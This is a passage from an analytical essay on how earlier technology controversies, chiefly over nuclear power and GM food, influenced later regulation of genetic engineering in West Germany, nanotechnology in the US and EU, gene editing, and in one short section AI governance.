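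Their chairman, the Social Democrat Wolf-Michael Catenhusen, had criticized nuclear policy, but he did not think genetics resembled nuclear power. He thought electronics was a closer comparison, and that nobody could simply say no to a technology of this kind. According to Gill, he told the Bundestag in 1984 that the commission would not argue about getting into or getting out of genetic engineering, which were terms from the nuclear dispute. He also thought the timing was better, because politicians had debated nuclear energy too late to direct its development, while genetic engineering was still taking shape.

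This is a problem for the simple version of the view, because the person best placed to choose the questions had explicitly rejected the old ones. Rejecting them also had a drawback. The earlier commission on nuclear energy had worked out four alternative energy policies, and the Greens wanted a similar comparison for genetic engineering, for example with organic farming. A Christian Democratic member would consider alternatives only where genetic engineering carried high risks. The majority saw no such risks, and the commission passed the question of organic farming to the government.

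Wolfgang van den Daele, one of the outside experts, later explained the difference by saying that civilian nuclear power has one purpose, generating electricity, but nobody could yet list the uses of genetic engineering. Gill accepts this, but adds that the commission never discussed the point and could at least have compared a few examples. Reinhard Ueberhorst, who had chaired the nuclear commission, argued that anyone who starts from the opportunities and risks of a single technique can no longer debate what kind of farming or health care people want. If he was right, the nuclear controversy had led to a better question than the one the genetic engineering commission chose.

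The biologist Ernst Ulrich von Weizsäcker also told the commission that genetic engineering might be dangerous even without accidents, because it worked. He argued that people would spread the organisms that suited them best, genetic variety would shrink, and fewer unusual individuals would remain to survive a new disease or a change in the environment. Members found this too theoretical and decided not to ask him for a longer study. Instead, they sent ten scientists narrower questions about releasing modified organisms.

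Almost all the ecologists among them advised caution, because the effects of introducing even ordinary species from elsewhere were hard to predict, and some of those species had caused serious problems. Members who had favoured releases then made concessions, and the commission recommended a five-year moratorium on releasing genetically modified microorganisms. Its best-known restriction was therefore based on experience with introduced species, which resemble modified microorganisms much more closely than nuclear reactors do.

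The commission delivered its report, with some 150 recommendations, in January 1987. The Bundestag debated it late at night, with ten minutes for each party. Its research committee held a hearing in March 1988. *Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung und Technologie* (1989) summarises the hearing. The invited experts broadly supported the commission's advice on releases but disagreed about the moratorium it had recommended. The committee responsible for health wanted to drop the moratorium, and the research committee recommended rejecting a Green motion for an immediate halt to all releases. In October 1989 the governing majority accepted most of the commission's recommendations but departed from the moratorium.

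### Chernobyl and the 1990 Act

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded in April 1986, when the commission was more than halfway through its work. Radkau writes that many Germans felt it as their deepest shock since the Second World War. Opposition to nuclear power became the dominant attitude, even among engineers. The protests were intense but short-lived, and many of the protesters moved on to campaigning against genetic engineering. At a conference in Heidelberg that year, critics of genetics took up the idea of residual risk, the danger that remains beyond anyone's control, which had been the most disputed issue in nuclear safety. The controversy over genetic engineering was already two years old, so Chernobyl cannot have started it, but the accident brought in more campaigners and gave them a vivid picture of what they feared.

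The pressure for a law came from a dispute over insulin. The Frankfurt chemical company Hoechst wanted to make human insulin by genetic engineering. According to The Scientist's *Biotech Plant Draws Fire in Germany*, environmental groups delayed the $40 million project at a time when the country had no binding rules for such plants. In September 1988 the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, made public participation part of the licensing procedure. Officials and companies had little relevant expertise, members of the public filed many objections, and for a while no company could obtain a licence. Gill describes how industry, which had resisted a special law on gene technology, suddenly demanded one.

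Opponents of the plant also went to court in the state of Hesse. According to Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology studies, writing in Bauer's collection, they argued that the risks of genetic engineering were unique and that parliament therefore had to authorise it explicitly, as it had authorised nuclear power a decade earlier. In November 1989 the court ordered Hoechst to stop building the insulin plant. The judges ruled that nobody could build or operate such a plant until parliament specifically allowed the technology, according to the Los Angeles Times' *W. German Gene Plant Blocked*. This is the clearest spillover from nuclear power into German gene law. The opponents borrowed the principle that parliament must decide, and their argument did not depend on fear of a nuclear-style accident.

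Regulation was thus strictest at the enforcement stage, before parliament had enacted any special law. The Gene Technology Act of June 1990 removed the obstacle the court had created. The Bundestag passed it with few members present, because public interest had peaked with the commission's report and Germans were now occupied with reunification. Parliament also had a reason to act that was unrelated to Hoechst or reactors, since the Act implemented one of the EU's 1990 directives on GMOs, which governments had to put into national law by October 1991 (Hasskarl 1994). Gill nonetheless gives the credit to citizens' groups, the Bundesrat and the courts, and very little to the commission.

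Jasanoff finds that the Act formally answered citizens' concerns but closed the preceding open political debate. It gave outsiders a larger place on the government's main advisory committee and created public hearings on releases. But it also made the state responsible for both promoting genetic engineering and protecting people from it. The first hearings broke down in procedural disputes, and in 1993 the government abolished the right to them. The Greens could not pay their representatives on the safety committee and considered replacing them with sympathetic officials. Jasanoff adds that the United States and Britain also allowed the technology to proceed, although their officials had defined the issue quite differently. According to Radkau, German opposition to nuclear power had been the strongest in the world, so this similar outcome suggests that the opposition had only a modest lasting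 effect on gene law.

Supporters of genetic engineering complained that the Act was too strict. In November 1992 the governing parties' majority on the Bundestag's research committee called German gene law the strictest and most comprehensive among industrial nations (*Beschlußempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Forschung, Technologie und Technikfolgenabschätzung*, 1992). They asked the government to relax it, for example by ending the three-month wait before scientists could begin low-risk research in a new laboratory. Two of the industry experts the committee consulted saw no need to amend the Act at that point. The complaints that the Act was too lenient and too strict can both be fair, since it was lenient compared with the court's ban and strict compared with foreign law. Much of its strictness lay in forms and waiting periods, which did little for citizens who wanted a say in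 what the technology was for.

### What the comparison taught and where it misled

Radkau thinks the nuclear comparison was, on the whole, good for the debate. It drove the debate forward for some years and led to some discoveries, because the two technologies had more in common than they first seemed to. Both forced people to decide how to treat a danger that nobody had yet observed. Wolf Häfele, a former head of West Germany's breeder reactor project, had accepted as early as 1973 that engineers working on high-risk technologies must consider even hypothetical accidents. Critics of genetic engineering could start from there and ask whether scientists should have to prove that an imagined disaster was impossible, or whether critics should have to prove that it was likely.

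The comparison also misled people. Radkau suspects that many opponents spent the early years waiting for an accident like Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, and that some thought AIDS might be one. No such accident came, and anyone waiting for one could easily overlook other kinds of harm. In 1989 tryptophan, a food supplement, killed at least 27 people and made well over a thousand ill. Three years later scientists still could not say whether genetic engineering had played a part. Gill mentions a much smaller surprise from 1990, when the first modified organisms released in Germany, petunias in Cologne, flowered in many colours but not the predicted ones. Nobody was hurt, but the result cast doubt on the assumption that scientists could predict how a modified organism would behave outdoors.

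A survey in Bauer's collection gives some idea of how widespread the fear of accidents was. Hans Mathias Kepplinger, who studied the German press, interviewed 30 leading gene researchers, 30 science journalists and 30 political editors. He asked them which of 13 risks of genetic engineering they took very or quite seriously. Five of the risks show the pattern:

| Risk taken seriously | Researchers (of 30) | Science journalists (of 30) | Political editors (of 30) |
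|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents that pollute the environment | 2 | 18 | 27 |
| Unintended creation of new pathogens | 3 | 23 | 28 |
| Systematic "breeding of humans" | 3 | 13 | 16 |
| Genetic discrimination in the job market | 15 | 23 | 18 |
| State-enforced abortion for genetic defects | 11 | 11 | 8 |

The researchers and the political editors differed most about accidents, which fits the view. However, the editors took 12 of the 13 risks more seriously than the researchers did. Kepplinger did not ask whether the editors were thinking of reactors, or claim that they represented political journalists in general.

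Radkau also regrets that the debate drifted toward eugenics, the attempt to improve a population by controlling who is born. He was not sure that the most urgent problems of genetic engineering had much to do with it. He traces the drift to the attention that left-wing and liberal intellectuals paid to anything resembling Nazi policy, and to old fears about Frankenstein that science fiction kept alive, rather than to the nuclear dispute. People can therefore carry over a harm from any part of the past they remember vividly, not only from the most recent technology scandal. The concern was also less clearly misplaced than Radkau suggests. More than a third of Kepplinger's researchers took state-enforced abortion seriously, and half were worried about discrimination at work.

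In other respects, Radkau thought critics of genetic engineering had learned too little from nuclear power. The nuclear industry's real secret had turned out to be its weak economics, yet few of these critics examined whether the commercial promises of genetic engineering were realistic. The critics also neglected biological containment, the attempt to make modified organisms safe in themselves, which he compared with the neglected question of inherently safe reactors. Anti-nuclear campaigners had included physicists who could rebut an industry brochure point by point, but very few German biologists joined the critics of genetics.

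The quality of the questions therefore depended on which part of the nuclear experience people chose to remember. In *Managing risks in biotechnology*, Gaivoronskaia and Solem (2001) focused on institutions. They contrasted the French nuclear programme, which stayed on track, with the American one, which accidents and corporate secrecy had derailed, and asked whether an industry is safer under state control than in private hands. That question applies to biotechnology even if it never has an accident like Chernobyl.

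### Whether controversies arrive faster each time

Bauer compared nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology in Europe and estimated how long after the first innovations each became publicly controversial. The delay was about 20 years for nuclear power, 12 to 15 for information technology and 8 to 10 for biotechnology. Bauer took the shortening delay as a sign that the public was becoming more sensitive to technology, and assumed that resistance to nuclear power had influenced resistance to later technologies. If he was right, nuclear power led people to object to later technologies sooner, though they may not have objected to the right things.

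Three cases cannot establish this. Three different delays would fall in descending order one time in six even if they were unrelated. The estimates also depend on where one starts counting. Bauer's list of commercial innovations in computing runs from 1954 to IBM's personal computer in 1981, so the delay before press coverage peaked in 1984 could be thirty years or three. His coverage figures for computing are Italian, while those for the other two technologies are German. The estimates measure only attention, not how soon governments made laws or how strict those laws were.

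The strength of the resistance does not follow the order of events either. Bauer judged it strongest against nuclear power, weakest against information technology and intermediate for biotechnology. If each controversy had prepared people for the next, computers should have met more opposition than they did. Differences between the technologies explain this better. A reactor can do enormous damage, and a country more or less has to accept or refuse it, whereas people can decide for themselves how much to use a computer.

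Changes in journalism may explain the shorter delays. Kepplinger found that criticism of technology appeared in 15 to 20% of the relevant German press items in 1965, and in 30 to 50% by 1986. He argued that in the mid-1960s, a decade before the occupation at Wyhl, journalists began to see themselves as critics who intervene in events. Such reporters would probably have questioned any new technology sooner, although the nuclear dispute may have encouraged them.

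### Nuclear lessons for AI

Writers on AI governance also draw on nuclear history, but more often on the history of weapons than of power stations. Hatz (2025) reviews 43 such works and sorts their lessons into four areas: the early years of a technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

The lessons from the early years are mostly warnings. Soviet spies obtained secrets from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and one author concludes that AI companies should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and rivals may refuse an AI agreement that locks in one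 country's lead for the same reason.

Other works use nuclear regulation as a model for regulating AI. Several propose controlling the supply of advanced chips, much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for a bomb. Some propose an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The works on domestic safety draw on the regulation of nuclear power stations. They suggest that developers should have to show that a risk is below a set limit before going ahead, and that companies should report accidents and near misses.

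Hatz finds that AI differs from nuclear technology in several ways. AI is software, so inspectors cannot count or seal it as they can nuclear material. Private companies lead its development, whereas states controlled nuclear technology from the start. AI also changes faster, and governments do not share a view of its dangers as they did of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima. The proposal to control chips has weaknesses too. Chips emit no radiation that would help inspectors find them, and once somebody publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it learned in training), restrictions on hardware may no longer contain the model.

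Hatz defends the comparison between nuclear technology and AI by arguing that people can learn even from policies that would fail for AI. This does not fully answer Radkau's worry, because opponents of genetic engineering also believed they were learning from nuclear power while they waited for the wrong kind of accident. Hatz also acknowledges that nuclear history happened only once, so nobody can observe how it would have gone under other policies. As AI has advanced, the works in the review have shifted their focus from the 1940s to later treaties and safety regulation, and Hatz suspects that the most relevant analogy may change faster than scholars can study it.

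The works on domestic safety are the most optimistic of the 43. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues are more doubtful about such rules. They see value in the testing and certification that governments require for reactors, aircraft and medicines, but these requirements assume that experts can specify the dangers in advance and contain them, which is difficult for AI systems that adapt and interact with one another after release.

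## The view that backlash fades before laws are written: nanotechnology after genetically modified food

Both views so far assume that an old scandal still matters when governments turn to the new technology. Sceptics doubt this because they think public anger often fades before a legislature has passed a law about the technology that caused it, so there is little chance of a law about a different one. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre, is a useful test because many scientists and officials in the early 2000s feared that it would face the same backlash as genetically modified food.

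### How public attention rises and falls

Anthony Downs, an American economist, gave the best-known account of why concern fades in his 1972 essay "Up and Down with Ecology". Thingfinder's *Issue-attention cycle* (2018) reproduces its main passages. Downs thought that most big domestic problems in the United States passed through the same five stages:

1. The problem exists and may worry some experts, but the public has not noticed it. Conditions are usually worse at this point than they are later, when people start to care.
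2. Dramatic events, such as the riots in American cities from 1965 to 1967, alarm the public. People also feel confident that the country can solve the problem fairly quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would be expensive, and that many of them benefit from the cause of the problem. Drivers produce much of the smog, for example, but want to keep their cars.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and others are simply bored, while a newer problem competes for their attention.
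5. The problem remains largely unsolved and attracts only occasional bursts of interest.

Downs expected the cycle for problems that make only a minority suffer, usually less than 15% of the population, that are caused by arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that are no longer exciting to watch.

Downs did not make clear whether people discover the costs before or after the government has acted. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that the order matters a great deal, because agencies do not close when the public loses interest. They tested the cycle on 2,071 cases in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, during or just after the period of greatest public concern. Activity then fell, but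 in the areas where they could compare both sides of the peak, it was on average 66% higher afterwards than before. The environment, Downs's own example, peaked in the last decade of the data, so they could not see what happened next. A reorganised agency is also not necessarily stricter.

If this view is right, backlash does the least to tighten later regulation when it fades before a law is passed. A scandal that leads to a new agency while the backlash lasts leaves behind officials who can deal with the next technology after the public has moved on. The European Food Safety Authority, created in response to the beef and dioxin scandals, is an example.

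### Which disasters lead to laws

Thomas Birkland, an American political scientist, studied which disasters lead to laws. He defined a potential focusing event narrowly, as one that is sudden, relatively rare, and harmful or suggestive of future harm. The harm must fall on a particular place or group, and officials and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. He called these events "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much effect one will have.

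*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill cleanup for fourteen years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. Public outrage over the highly visible damage ended the deadlock, and the Oil Pollution Act followed in 1990. The results of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident were less concrete, because its effects were intangible and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. This is hard to reconcile with Vogel's view that the accident led to much tighter standards, unless nuclear regulators did most of the tightening under powers they already had.

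In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) review later research, which has made scholars more cautious about what one event can do. Single events tend not to open an opportunity for new policy. Opportunities come after people have accumulated experience of the same problem, and they last only while the public and the media are still following the disaster and the recovery. Sudden events and severe or widespread damage make an opportunity more likely, but on a contested subject more attention may make agreement harder. School shootings, for example, dominate the news in the United States but do not often change policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the cause. DeLeo and colleagues also warn that a new law does not prove that anyone has learned anything, since many laws passed after disasters only give more money to existing programmes. According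 to the Scholars Strategy Network's *Thomas A. Birkland*, Birkland called official reports on the lessons of a disaster "fantasy documents" that officials write for political purposes.

### Why attention should fade faster between technologies

Downs's and Birkland's work gives several reasons to expect little spillover, though neither was writing about it. A new technology usually has no victims yet, so no one can testify about it as forcefully as people who lost a child or a livelihood to an old one. Those people have every reason to demand a law, but it will be about what harmed them, such as beef or oil tankers.

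Timing is another obstacle. If the opportunity to pass stricter rules lasts only while people are following a disaster, it will often be gone by the time the next technology reaches the market. When Congress acted on oil spills in 1990, it had been debating the subject for fourteen years and knew the options, whereas legislators who want to regulate something new usually have to define it first.

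Companies also remember what happened to their predecessors, so they can start lobbying, funding safety studies and disputing unwelcome comparisons before opponents have organised. They can also promise jobs and cures, which makes the losses from regulation seem concrete while the harms are still hypothetical. In Downs's terms, people may be thinking about the costs of a solution before they are alarmed about the problem.

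There is also a reasonable case that backlash can lead to stricter rules. A young technology has few customers and employees, so strict rules affect few people, whereas limits on cars would have affected millions of drivers. Downs also acknowledged that part of an old problem could regain public attention by becoming linked to a new one. Campaigners can make this link deliberately, and some tried to with nanotechnology.

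### Expecting another GMO

When the US government launched its National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, few policymakers worried about the environment. The historian Patrick McCray notes in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 1* that less than 1% of the $464 million for nanotechnology in the 2001 budget went to the Environmental Protection Agency. By 2003 officials could no longer ignore the subject. McCray traces the change to popular culture, celebrity and activism rather than to laboratory developments.

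In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published an article in *Wired* warning that tiny machines might reproduce themselves out of control. Disputes over GM crops were part of his motive. In late 2002 the novelist Michael Crichton published *Prey*, in which a company working for the Pentagon releases a swarm of such machines. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation that had campaigned against GM food, attacked nanotechnology in its report *The Big Down* and asked governments to halt the commercial production of new nanomaterials. The group's move from one technology to the next is the clearest sign of spillover in this case.

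On 9 April 2003 the House Committee on Science held what Semiconductor Digest (2003) described as the first congressional hearing on how nanotechnology might affect society. Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology research centre at Rice University, said the field had a considerable "wow index". But she warned that mishandled concerns about a new technology could turn "wow into yuck and ultimately into bankrupt", and gave the GM food industry as her example. Representative Michael Honda, a California Democrat who was co-sponsoring a nanotechnology bill, wrote that policymakers still had a chance to deal with unintended consequences in advance, unlike with GM food.

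The comparison appealed both to Colvin, who was trying to protect a promising field, and to the ETC Group, which wanted to stop much of it. Most of the industry's supporters took it as a lesson about communication. The 2005 review *Nanotoxicology* blamed low European support for GMOs on companies that had not explained the benefits early enough and on regulators who had not acknowledged people's concerns.

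McCray thinks Colvin's phrase was a good sound bite but poor history. Genetic engineering had critics from the beginning, so it never had a period of pure "wow", and the large agricultural companies prospered even after the public turned against their products. GM crops are also living things that farmers release into the environment to grow food, while much nanotechnology involves nothing alive.

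### Competing comparisons

GMOs were only one of the precedents available. McCray and Eardley-Pryor, in *Take a Little Risk?*, argue that supporters and opponents alike used past controversies to influence opinion and policy. In a second essay, McCray, in *Regulating Nanotechnology Via Analogy, Pt. 2*, shows that the choice of precedent depended on how people defined nanotechnology, and that each one suggested a different kind of rule:

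| Precedent | What nanotechnology would be | Rule it suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | A hazardous material, especially for workers | Toxicity tests and workplace controls |
| Radioactive fallout | An invisible, worldwide threat | A ban, as in the 1963 treaty on nuclear tests |
| Recombinant DNA | A set of laboratory techniques | Research guidelines rather than law |
| DDT | A substance that kills pests | Existing pesticide rules |

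The comparison with asbestos had the best scientific basis. Carbon nanotubes, a nanomaterial, are long and thin like asbestos fibres, and many studies found that they could be toxic in similar ways. Asbestos was also a discouraging example for American regulators. The EPA had tried to ban it under the general chemicals law after decades of evidence, but in 1991 a federal appeals court lifted most of the ban because the agency had not shown that it was the "least burdensome" option. The EPA would therefore have had great difficulty using that law to ban a new material that had not yet hurt anyone.

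The recombinant DNA precedent suited companies because the American guidelines of the 1970s applied to federally funded research and had helped biotechnology become a business quickly. Comparisons with radioactive fallout suited people who wanted a halt. Industry sometimes rejected such comparisons. *The Power of Analogies for Imagining and Governing Emerging Technologies*, a 2018 study, describes a public discussion in which a student compared nanotechnology with radioactivity and a consumer representative thought asbestos was a better comparison. An industry representative called the analogy misleading and said that food companies had used nanotechnology since the 1960s.

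### What British researchers took from the GM dispute

In Britain the GM controversy was more recent and more painful. For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed ten people involved in it between February and April 2004, including regulators, scientists, campaigners and an industry executive. The researchers doubted that comparing the two technologies directly was worth much, but thought the government's earlier failures were instructive.

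Their main criticism resembles Gill's and Radkau's complaints about West Germany. British officials had assessed the risks of GM crops with methods taken from nuclear power and farm chemicals, which dealt with one product at a time and with dangers that experts could specify in advance. John Beringer, who had chaired the government's advisory committee on GM releases, told them that it was easy to approve a single insect-resistant crop, because it would cover little land and affect few birds. But if every farmer grew such crops, the effect would be enormous, and no one had the job of adding it up. People also had other objections, for example to corporate control of food, but there was no official way to raise them, so they argued about safety instead. Kearnes and colleagues called this reuse of old assessment methods a tendency to "fight the last war".

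They also rejected the idea that campaign groups had manufactured the controversy. Greenpeace protested against the first shipload of Monsanto's GM soy in 1996 and then was unsure what to do. Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998. The national groups were largely responding to unease that new local networks had already expressed. This suggests that opposition can take a year or two to organise after a technology goes on sale, so the absence of protest against nanotechnology in 2004 was weak evidence that backlash had faded.

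Their remedy was public debate about the purposes of nanotechnology as well as its risks, before companies and ministers had made the main decisions. *Moving engagement upstream* (Rogers-Hayden, 2007) examines a 2004 British inquiry as an early case of such consultation. The inquiry, by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, recommended tight regulation of nanoparticles. *Governing at the Nanoscale* (Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon, 2006) reports on a project that brought scientists together with members of the public. According to *Democratic Situations*, the Dutch government appointed a committee to fund a national dialogue and suggested topics such as the integrity of the human body and the gap between rich and poor countries.

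### What happened to the public and the law

The backlash against nanotechnology did not come. The 2013 review *Frames and comparators* found that critics had failed to mobilise any significant part of the public, apart from occasional demonstrations, mostly in France. The press had written more about benefits than risks. In Grenoble, a French centre of nanotechnology research, activists painted "No Nano" on the city's old fortress, but this was an exception.

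Nanotechnology had an event that might have become a focusing event. Chinese doctors reported that two factory workers had died and five had fallen ill, and linked the deaths to nanoparticles they found in fluid around the workers' lungs. *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* describes the case as a reason for continuing uncertainty. The case was a weak candidate by Birkland's definition, because the harm occurred in one factory and became known through a medical article rather than reaching the public and officials all at once.

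In the United States, Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act in December 2003. The Act organised and funded research, including on social and environmental effects, but it put no duties on companies that made or sold nanomaterials, and Congress has never passed a law that does. David Rejeski of the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies was still warning senators in 2008 that shoppers might one day look for a "No-Nano" label. Agencies relied on their general powers. In 2017, for example, the EPA used the chemicals law to require a one-time report from companies that made or processed certain nanoscale materials. Policymakers in Washington paid attention to nanotechnology, as they did to the social media bills that later stalled there, but this led to a research programme and very little regulation.

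The European Union went further. In 2008 the European Commission concluded that existing law in principle covered the risks, but in April 2009 the European Parliament disagreed. Over the next decade the EU adopted much of what the Parliament wanted. A 2009 regulation on cosmetics required companies to notify the Commission before they sold most products containing nanomaterials, and to mark those ingredients "nano" on the label. A 2011 regulation extended the labelling requirement to food. That year the Commission also published a definition of nanomaterials for regulators to use, although the risk scientist Andrew Maynard argued that a precise definition would get in the way of good regulation. Since 2020 companies have had to supply specific data on the nanoforms of chemicals they register in the EU.

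These rules have lasted. In July 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the cosmetics law, but a Parliament committee sided with member governments in taking a more cautious line on nanomaterials, according to National Law Review's *Chemicals Omnibus VI* (2026). A provisional deal in June 2026 kept the duty to notify but shortened the waiting period before a product can go on sale, according to Personal Care Insights' *EU reaches landmark Omnibus VI deal*. Parliament and the member governments still had to adopt the deal formally.

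The European outcome does not fit the sceptics' view well. They predict that public anger will fade before a law is ready, but Europe enacted several laws on nanomaterials without much public anger at any point. The rules were moderate and mostly about information, and there was nothing comparable to the five-year halt in GM approvals.

### Why there was no backlash

The simplest explanation within Downs's scheme is that fear of nanotechnology rose and then faded. This fits Congress, where interest was greatest around 2003, but is much less convincing for the public, which seems never to have reached the stage of alarm. The 2005 toxicology review noted how little people knew about nanotechnology in everyday products. Priest (2009), in *Risk Communication for Nanobiotechnology*, thought that people prioritize the issues competing for their attention and set aside those whose risks are remote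 and uncertain.

Experts, by contrast, went on worrying. In *Factors influencing societal response of nanotechnology*, a 2012 study of 17 experts in north-west Europe, 15 compared nanotechnology with genetic modification when they discussed its use in food and pesticides. The main carryover from GMOs was an expectation among professionals that the public would object.

A second explanation is that governments prevented a backlash by acting early. According to Bosso (2024), governments paid for research into nanotechnology's environmental and health risks while companies were still developing the products, unlike with the synthetic pesticides of the post-war years. *Frames and comparators* likewise finds that officials investigated concerns that they would have dismissed as unscientific in the early days of biotechnology. Such research could have prevented the kind of accident that starts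 a controversy.

Public consultation is less likely to have done the same. Few people took part, and a workshop cannot reassure millions of others who have never heard of the subject. Priest regarded consultation as partly a defensive strategy and said it was hard to distinguish in practice from market research or propaganda. Consultation also did not calm opposition in France, which held a national public debate on nanotechnology in 2009 and 2010. Opponents disrupted several of the meetings, though the debate probably did not cause the opposition, which was already active in Grenoble.

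The remaining possibility is that nanotechnology was never much like GM food. Ronald Sandler and William Kay argued at the time that the analogy overstated the likelihood of a backlash and gave people the wrong reasons for consulting the public, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech issues not like GMO controversy*. Priest's idea of "cultural resonance" helps to explain the difference. Some technologies seem to violate widely shared values, while others that are equally dangerous do not. GM food reached Europeans just after the mad cow crisis, whereas nanotechnology came in products that people already wanted, such as stain-resistant clothes, sunscreens and tyres.

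This explanation fits the evidence best, though it benefits from hindsight, and it is weakest for nanomaterials in food and farming, the uses closest to GM food. Companies had reason to hold back such products. The 2015 review *Nanopesticides and Nanofertilizers* quotes a representative of the European Crop Protection Association, who said that the industry feared a rejection like that of GMOs. The review accepts that this fear and the growing regulatory burden reduced companies' interest, but gives more weight to the lack of any clear benefit from making pesticides smaller. If some firms did withdraw products to avoid a controversy, the GMO dispute affected nanotechnology without any action by voters or legislators, and the lack of public opposition afterward is poor evidence that the public would have accepted those products.

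Better data could separate these explanations. Surveys that asked the same question every year or two from about 2000 would show whether concern rose and fell or stayed low throughout. If consultation worked, countries that did a lot of it should have had less opposition than similar countries that did little, including over the most sensitive products. If the analogy was wrong, food and pesticides should have attracted far more opposition than electronics or tyres within each country. Company records of abandoned products would show how much the industry's caution contributed.

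None of this would establish whether the GMO controversy influenced Europe's rules on nanomaterials. Like the GM label, the "nano" label tells shoppers about an ingredient whether or not anyone has shown it to be harmful. But European law already required lists of ingredients, and the Parliament might have asked for the "nano" label anyway. Evidence would be in the drafts and committee amendments from 2008 to 2011. If members defended the label by citing GM soy, the controversy had some influence on the law, more than a decade after the protests.

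## The view that a past backlash makes governments more lenient

Governments can look back on an old controversy and decide that they gave way to the public too easily. People who think Europe kept useful genetically modified crops out of its fields for no good reason will want it to regulate the next technology more leniently. Some writers argue that governments should draw this lesson. It is harder to show that governments have drawn it, because a government that relaxes its rules is usually also under pressure from companies.

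American policy on nanotechnology might be an early example, since fear of a dispute like the one over GMOs preceded a law that placed no requirements on companies. But Congress rarely regulates a material before it has hurt anyone, so it might have passed the same law without that fear.

### The argument for treating new technologies equally

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University who co-wrote the 2009 paper on nanotechnology oversight, has made the fullest argument for leniency. *Lessons for New Technologies* (Marchant, 2008) describes how press coverage and campaigns can stigmatise an unfamiliar technology, until one accident of a kind that familiar industries survive sets back the whole field. His examples include the StarLink affair, in which a GM maize that regulators had not approved for people to eat got into the food supply. Nobody fell ill, but the affair cost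 millions of dollars.

Marchant's argument is close to Kasperson's social amplification of risk, but he goes further and calls the resulting rules discriminatory. His best evidence is herbicide-tolerant crops. Breeders can make a crop tolerate a weedkiller through genetic engineering, or by using chemicals or radiation to cause random mutations and keeping the plants that survive spraying. Random mutation is the less precise method, yet in 2008 both the United States and the EU regulated only the engineered version strictly.

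Marchant wanted governments to reject the precautionary principle, because nobody has settled how much risk or evidence should trigger it. Norway had used it to ban cornflakes with added vitamins, and Denmark had used it to ban cranberry drinks with added vitamin C, until courts overturned the bans. He also wanted American law to forbid regulators from treating a product differently because of how companies make it. He proposed a voluntary government programme to certify safety testing.

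The point about herbicide-tolerant crops is hard to answer if safety is the only concern. But many Europeans had other objections to GM crops, such as corporate control of food, and treating equally safe products the same way does not address those objections. Marchant's account is also weak evidence that governments become lenient, because he expected the opposite. He thought that "a tsunami of media, activist, and congressional sensationalism" often overwhelmed reluctant regulators, and he urged legislators to resist it.

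One of Marchant's cases suggests that such pressure can pass quickly. Soon after a German company began selling a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano, dozens of customers complained of inhalation injuries and several went to hospital. Some organisations called for a halt to all nanotechnology products. A few days later the German government announced that the cleaner contained no nanotechnology, and the press lost interest. Marchant saw a double standard, since the injuries were no less real. The alarm did not lead to a ban on nanotechnology.

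### The argument that social media is a poor guide to AI

A similar dispute about information technology began before generative AI. In *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, Thierer (2012) warned against applying the precautionary principle to information technology. In January 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued against senators and campaigners who wanted Congress to regulate AI early because it had regulated social media too late.

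ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?* begins with the assumption that early rules would have made the online world better. People disagree about what "better" means. Some want platforms to remove more harmful posts, while others want them to remove fewer to protect free speech. Banning children from platforms would protect some of them but cut others off from friends and communities. People who share a goal can still disagree about how to reach it. Congress has failed to pass a privacy law partly because members cannot agree on whether individuals should be able to sue or whether federal law should override state laws.

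ITIF adds that rules often have unintended effects, such as when a law meant to reduce online sex trafficking puts sex workers in danger. It also argues that nobody in the mid-2000s could have foreseen today's social media, that nobody can foresee AI twenty years from now, and that regulating too early would seriously harm the United States while it is losing ground to China. It ends with a moderate recommendation that Congress identify specific harms from AI and regulate those.

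The privacy example weakens ITIF's argument. ITIF says Congress should have passed a national law years ago, so it concedes that waiting was a mistake in that case. Uncertainty about the future is as much a reason to write rules that legislators can revise as it is to wait, because a young industry is easier to change than an established one. ITIF does not claim that Congress regulated social media too strictly, and that would be hard to argue, since American law mostly shielded the platforms. It therefore rejects the lesson drawn from regret over social media without offering one from past over-regulation. Europe's GMO rules are a better test of whether over-regulation provides such a lesson.

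### How gene editing inherited the GMO rules

Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen point, and an edited plant need not contain genes from any other species. The EU adopted its directive on GMOs in 2001, before the best-known editing tool, CRISPR, was developed in 2012. The directive exempted plants that breeders had altered with chemicals or radiation, on the grounds that these methods had a long safety record.

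French organisations led by the Confédération paysanne, the farmers' union that José Bové helped to found, asked the courts to apply the GMO rules to newer methods of causing mutations. In July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that the exemption did not cover methods that had mostly developed since 2001. Edited plants therefore legally counted as GMOs, although they had caused no scandal of their own and no legislature had voted on how to treat them.

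This is a clear spillover at enactment, and campaigners from the earlier dispute helped bring it about. But the GMO backlash does not explain all of it, because the 1990 directive had already defined GMOs in much the same way years earlier.
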